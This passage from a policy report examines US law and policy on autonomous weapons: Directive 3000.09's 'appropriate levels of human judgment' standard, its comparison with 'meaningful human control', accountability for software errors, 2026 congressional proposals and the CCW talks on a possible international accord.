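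- **Time to respond:** a land-based version of the Phalanx gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, so troops have less need to fire back at once.

Its best-known historical example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam. U.S. aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

These examples are good evidence that precision can save lives, but weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. People chose the bridge, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover laser-guided munitions that an operator guides manually. Video analysis and damage estimates inform human decisions. The Phalanx selects its own targets, but recognizing incoming projectiles is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian. The closest comparison is the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, which targets armored vehicles.

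The 2019 paper goes further and suggests that using an autonomous weapon might itself be a precaution a commander should take. For example, a system that attacks enemy forces as they enter a mountain pass could be more discriminate than a minefield or an artillery barrage. In 2017, however, the United States cautioned that the law does not necessarily require states to use "smart" weapons whenever they have them. The two positions are compatible if any duty to use such weapons depends on the circumstances, but they leave commanders uncertain about when it applies.

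In 2023 the United States proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons, which the U.S. Department of Defense lists among its CCW papers. The articles set out prohibitions and other measures for states to meet their existing obligations under the law of war. Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others submitted draft articles under the same title in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. This approach follows from the argument in section 6.5.9. If existing duties already bind the people who use these weapons, states mainly need to spell out how to comply.

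### Can a commander judge in advance?

Critics reply that some judgments cannot be made before the weapon finds its target. Whether a house is a military objective may depend on who is using it that afternoon. The ICRC (2026) argues that such judgments depend on context and are poorly suited to generalized target profiles. It considers them particularly difficult in attacks on people, whose status can change rapidly before a strike. A soldier may surrender or collapse from a wound seconds before the munition arrives. If the commander cannot see this and the software cannot recognize it, nobody makes the judgment that the law requires.

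The United States replies that commanders must judge the expected harm when they decide to attack, and that they can do so for a whole period of operation. The 2019 paper compares this with anti-tank mines, which a force may lawfully lay without knowing which tank will set them off. Directive 3000.09, in the extracts Danzin reprints in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, also requires the weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input from an operator.

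This reply is convincing for a short search of an empty desert. It weakens as the search grows longer, the area grows larger and more civilians move through it, because the commander's original information goes out of date. It is weakest for weapons that target people, because these weapons, unlike anti-tank mines, have to recognize surrender.

### Errors that nobody expects

Proportionality depends on the harm a commander expects, which is a further problem if software fails in ways nobody anticipated. A commander who has read only favorable test results may honestly expect no civilian deaths. The law judges the decision by the information available at the time, so knowing less about the software's weaknesses may make its use easier to defend.

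The United States answers that rigorous testing and training give commanders a reasonable idea of what a weapon will do. The 2019 paper also warns against using a weapon in ways its developers did not plan for or test. For example, a missile built to strike a target an operator has chosen may cause unexpected problems if a commander uses it to find its own target.

But the United States does not regard rigorous testing as a legal duty, so the legal assessment depends on information that only policy obliges the department to produce. The Manual also treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training, as precautions that the law does not require. Boothby replies that if people know such measures prevent misidentification, the duty to take feasible precautions should include them. The same reasoning would make at least some testing a legal duty.

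Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has proposed a more flexible test for uncertainty, which Boothby endorses. Under this test, the law sets no single threshold of doubt, and an attacker must be confident enough in the circumstances. A commander who knows how little a new system's testing covers may not be confident enough to use it in an unfamiliar city.

### Who answers for the mistakes

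Responsibility is the hardest of these problems for the U.S. position. If the munition destroys a school bus, the engineers may have met their specifications, the lawyer may have reviewed the weapon properly, and the commander may have relied in good faith on the test results. Each could then point to someone else's part in the decision, and perhaps none of them committed a crime. The 2017 paper concedes that accidents and equipment malfunctions do not violate the law of war, even if they kill civilians.

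The United States replies that states are responsible for how their armed forces use these weapons, and that individuals are responsible for their own decisions. A person who uses an autonomous weapon to target civilians remains responsible for doing so. People who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could face consequences, at least under domestic law. The 2019 paper adds that automatic logs could make incidents easier to investigate.

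Schmitt (2013) replied similarly to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which had criticized autonomous weapons. He argued that people still decide how to program the weapon and when to launch it, so someone can be responsible even if nobody controls the particular strike.

That is a good answer when someone acted recklessly or intended the harm. It is less satisfying for the bus, because if nobody broke the law, there may be no violation for which to hold anyone responsible. The same is true when an ordinary bomb malfunctions, but autonomy could make the problem more common, because software can make a predictable number of mistakes while working as its designers expected. A commander who knows that the munition will probably hit three or four civilian vehicles cannot easily call those strikes accidents. They have to count as expected harm, which the commander must justify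 under proportionality before the launch.

### AI in current U.S. targeting

Public evidence about U.S. operations is still thin, and most of it concerns AI that helps people choose targets, not weapons that select them alone. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

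According to coverage republished by Newswav, an investigation by *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian known to have died in a series of acknowledged AI-assisted airstrikes. This does not establish that the software caused the death. People may have chosen the target for other reasons, or the harm may have come from the choice of bomb.

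Just Security connected the Tomahawk missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, with concern over reports of widespread algorithmic targeting in the Iran campaign, but noted that AI's contribution to the strike was not yet clear. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

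Some members of Congress want to extend the rules to this software. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the department to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) examine Senate efforts and argue that important gaps remain in protections for civilians.

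The 2019 paper already provides a legal test for software that recommends targets. An outsider applying it to a particular strike would need to know how often the software mistook civilians for military targets, what other information the operator had, and how much time the operator had to check. The public accounts of the al-Rawi and Minab strikes do not settle these questions.

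## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The law of war requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it does not specify how much of the attack they may leave to a machine. Defense Department policy addresses that question in one sentence, which first appeared in the original Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Under it, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "shall" be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 directive changed "shall" to "will" and kept the rest of the sentence.

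Under the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Defense Department must design weapons that allow human judgment, but a commander does not have to exercise that judgment at any particular moment. A separate paragraph requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The design requirement covers the operator's controls and training as well as hardware and software. Under the 2023 text, the controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take, show the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. A munition with excellent software could therefore fail the requirement if its crew cannot tell when it has started to search for targets on its own.

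### No ban, and no approval of every attack

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service explained that U.S. policy requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which is broader than manual control and does not require it. A person could make all of those decisions before launch. The Service also noted that the policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports have often made the policy sound stricter than it is.

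The confusion may come from the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons, which requires an operator to choose the target. This condition is easy to mistake for a rule about all weapons. The department is also allowed to build weapons that choose their own targets, usually after senior review. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the department has developed lethal autonomous weapons, but they have said the United States may have to if its competitors do.

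### Why the United States wants a flexible standard

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW talks, gives the most detailed explanation of the phrase. In the paper's view, the appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. For example, a computer may be better at calculating how to intercept a rocket, while a person should decide whether to switch the system on.

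The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike might control every aspect of the weapon but exercise little judgment. Automation can also improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation. The paper cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot briefly loses control, but the aircraft does what the pilot would want.

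This example shows that less control can serve human intentions, but it only weakly supports automated targeting. Pilots almost never want to hit the ground, so the software needs little information about their reasons. Whether a commander would want to attack a particular truck depends on who is in it, what it is carrying and who else is on the road.

The United States objected to "human control" as an international standard. It argued that states interpret the term differently, and that control systems vary so much that lessons from one weapon may not apply to another. It also argued that the aims of existing treaties are distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that control is at most a means to those ends. Its final objection was that new technology would soon make any codified standard obsolete. This is less convincing, because the Defense Department's own standard has lasted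 since 2012, although it has lasted partly because it is so general.

### Meaningful human control in three cases

Campaigners and many governments prefer the standard of *meaningful human control*, but they do not all define it the same way. Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of campaign groups, demanded human control over the selection and engagement of targets "for each individual attack". Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) emphasized that users must understand how a weapon functions. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, uses "control" to mean both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. It would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

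The two standards are closest on automatic defense against incoming missiles. The 2018 paper considers less human involvement more appropriate there, because a machine can hit projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. Human Rights Watch wrongly describes these weapons as semi-autonomous, but accepts that the exemption may be legitimate. Strictly requiring human control over each attack could still be a problem, because a crew may not have time to approve each interception.

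These defenses can also endanger people. Patriot, one of the paper's examples of useful autonomy, has accidentally shot down friendly aircraft. According to the paper, such failures often result from operator error, which better training could prevent. If so, a crew needs to understand the system as well as be able to stop it.

The standards differ for a loitering munition that a commander releases over a bounded area for an hour. Under the U.S. standard, the commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. The 2018 paper compares artillery to a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, because the whole complex is a military objective. The munition's sensors could also search for something that civilian objects generally lack, such as an enemy radar signal. The U.S. standard would be harder to meet if the area included a market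 and the munition searched for trucks.

The munition might not meet the campaign's 2018 wording even if used over the headquarters, because nobody controls the choice of each target. A looser version of meaningful human control might allow its use against radars if the area and time were limited and the commander understood the weapon well. If it targeted people, Human Rights Watch would ban it, while U.S. policy would allow it with the required approvals.

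The hour also creates a problem under the U.S. standard. The 2018 paper acknowledges that an attack on an authorized target can become "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since authorization, such as when the parties agree to a ceasefire. Operators could not relay that change to a munition without a communications link.

The third case is an operator who approves a machine's recommendations in seconds. Reflexive approval is inadequate under both standards, and the two sides disagree mostly about what to call it. The 2018 paper would call it control with little or no judgment, while under Human Rights Watch's definition it would not be real control, because it lacks mental judgment.

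The directive may do little to ensure that operators have enough time to judge each target. Because an operator selects each target, the weapon usually needs no senior review. Its design must still allow for judgment, but a good design cannot help much if a commander gives the operator four seconds per target. The main safeguards are then the policy duty of appropriate care and the legal duty to take feasible precautions, including steps to verify the target.

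### Human Rights Watch's objections

In its 2023 review of the directive, Human Rights Watch complained that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. The United States had already argued in the 2018 paper that no fixed level would suit every weapon. That is a good reason for a flexible standard, but not for such a vague one. The department could publish examples of designs that fall short, much as the United States used reflexive button-pressing in the 2018 paper as an example of operators falling short.

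The directive partly specifies who decides what level of judgment is appropriate. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewing officials must verify that the design, and later the training and doctrine, allow appropriate judgment. For exempt weapons, the services largely decide for themselves. It is unclear how often the senior officials have used their power. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the directive had not yet required a senior review of any weapon.

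Human Rights Watch also objected to the change from "shall" to "will", because it reads "shall" as a legal obligation and "will" as a prediction. A Pentagon official told civil society groups that this was not "an intentional change" and that the wording followed the department's style guide, which rules out "shall". This reply is convincing, since the directive was an internal policy under either wording.

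The change to the standard for testing and training probably matters more. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated, while the 2023 text requires them to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. No test can guarantee how a weapon will perform in battle, so the new wording is more realistic. It also gives officials more discretion, because they decide how much confidence is sufficient.

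The department also deleted several references to "control". The official said this was for technical accuracy and that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. One deleted phrase was "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Other parts of the 2023 text still require protection against interference by unauthorized parties, so the deletion seems to have changed the wording more than the policy.

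### How firmly the standard binds

The standard applies only to the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch notes that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. The waiver for urgent military need can remove the senior officials' check but not the duty to design for human judgment. The department could remove that duty by revising or canceling the directive, which its own rules require it to update or cancel within ten years.

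Congress has required the department to report on its policy, but has not required it to keep the standard. The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions in recent defense acts:

- The 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and to explain the reasons.
- The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
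- The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the standard into law. Its draft of the 2027 defense bill, completed on June 10, 2026, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). This wording goes further than the directive's sentence because it covers what people do as well as what the design allows.

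The draft would require that operators can supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon would also have to record how it selected targets. On a plain reading, a loitering munition without a communications link would have difficulty meeting these requirements. The draft would create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomy. The draft would also give new testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

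In mid-2026 these provisions were still a committee proposal. To become law, they needed approval from the full Senate and the House, and then the president's signature.

Neither of the administration's main 2026 initiatives on military autonomy has itself changed the directive. President Trump's June memorandum ordered an update, but the 2023 text stays in force until the department replaces it. In September, Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. A new combatant command requires legislation, although the November 30 memo suggests that the Secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

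The directive applies to all combatant commands, so it would cover the new one. However, it gives the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies the duty to design weapons that allow for human judgment. If the new command receives its own power to acquire weapons, which the planners intend to discuss with Congress, the department should give it the same duty.

### The U.S. position abroad

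The United States has mainly promoted voluntary commitments abroad. In November 2023 the State Department published a legally non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. By November 27, 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, and the Congressional Research Service still gave that figure in March 2026. A 2021 U.S. proposal for a code of conduct on autonomous weapons had won little support, according to Human Rights Watch.

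In the CCW talks, states have begun to combine the two standards. On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. It sets out elements for a possible international instrument, including a requirement for both control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes the preparatory meeting where the group's chair presented the report. There, the United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as an important advance, although in 2018 it had called the focus on human control misplaced.

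The United States probably conceded less than this suggests. The report links control to compliance with existing law, much as the 2018 paper treated control as a means rather than an end, and it creates no binding rules. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said at the experts' session that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Panama regretted that the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute.

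The report also describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by their operator. The chair explained that this excludes attacks on a specific group that personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, but includes cases where the system chooses targets within a general class. This description is close to the U.S. definitions, and Directive 3000.09 draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

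The report differs from the directive mainly in relying on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. A drone able to choose its own targets would seem to qualify even if its users always chose them, whereas under the directive it might count as semi-autonomous. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari warns that the report's wording could also cover parts of a sensor network merely because they can contribute to targeting.

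Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report did not fully reflect progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The United States wanted more discussion first. In September it asked for a multi-year mandate, with possible subgroups on legal and technical issues, because states had not yet agreed on how existing law applies or when modified weapons need a new review.

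*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of a binding agreement when the CCW review conference opened on November 16, 2026. The campaign counted about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

On November 21 the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The outcome is consistent with the U.S. request for a multi-year mandate. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so the United States can still block a binding text.
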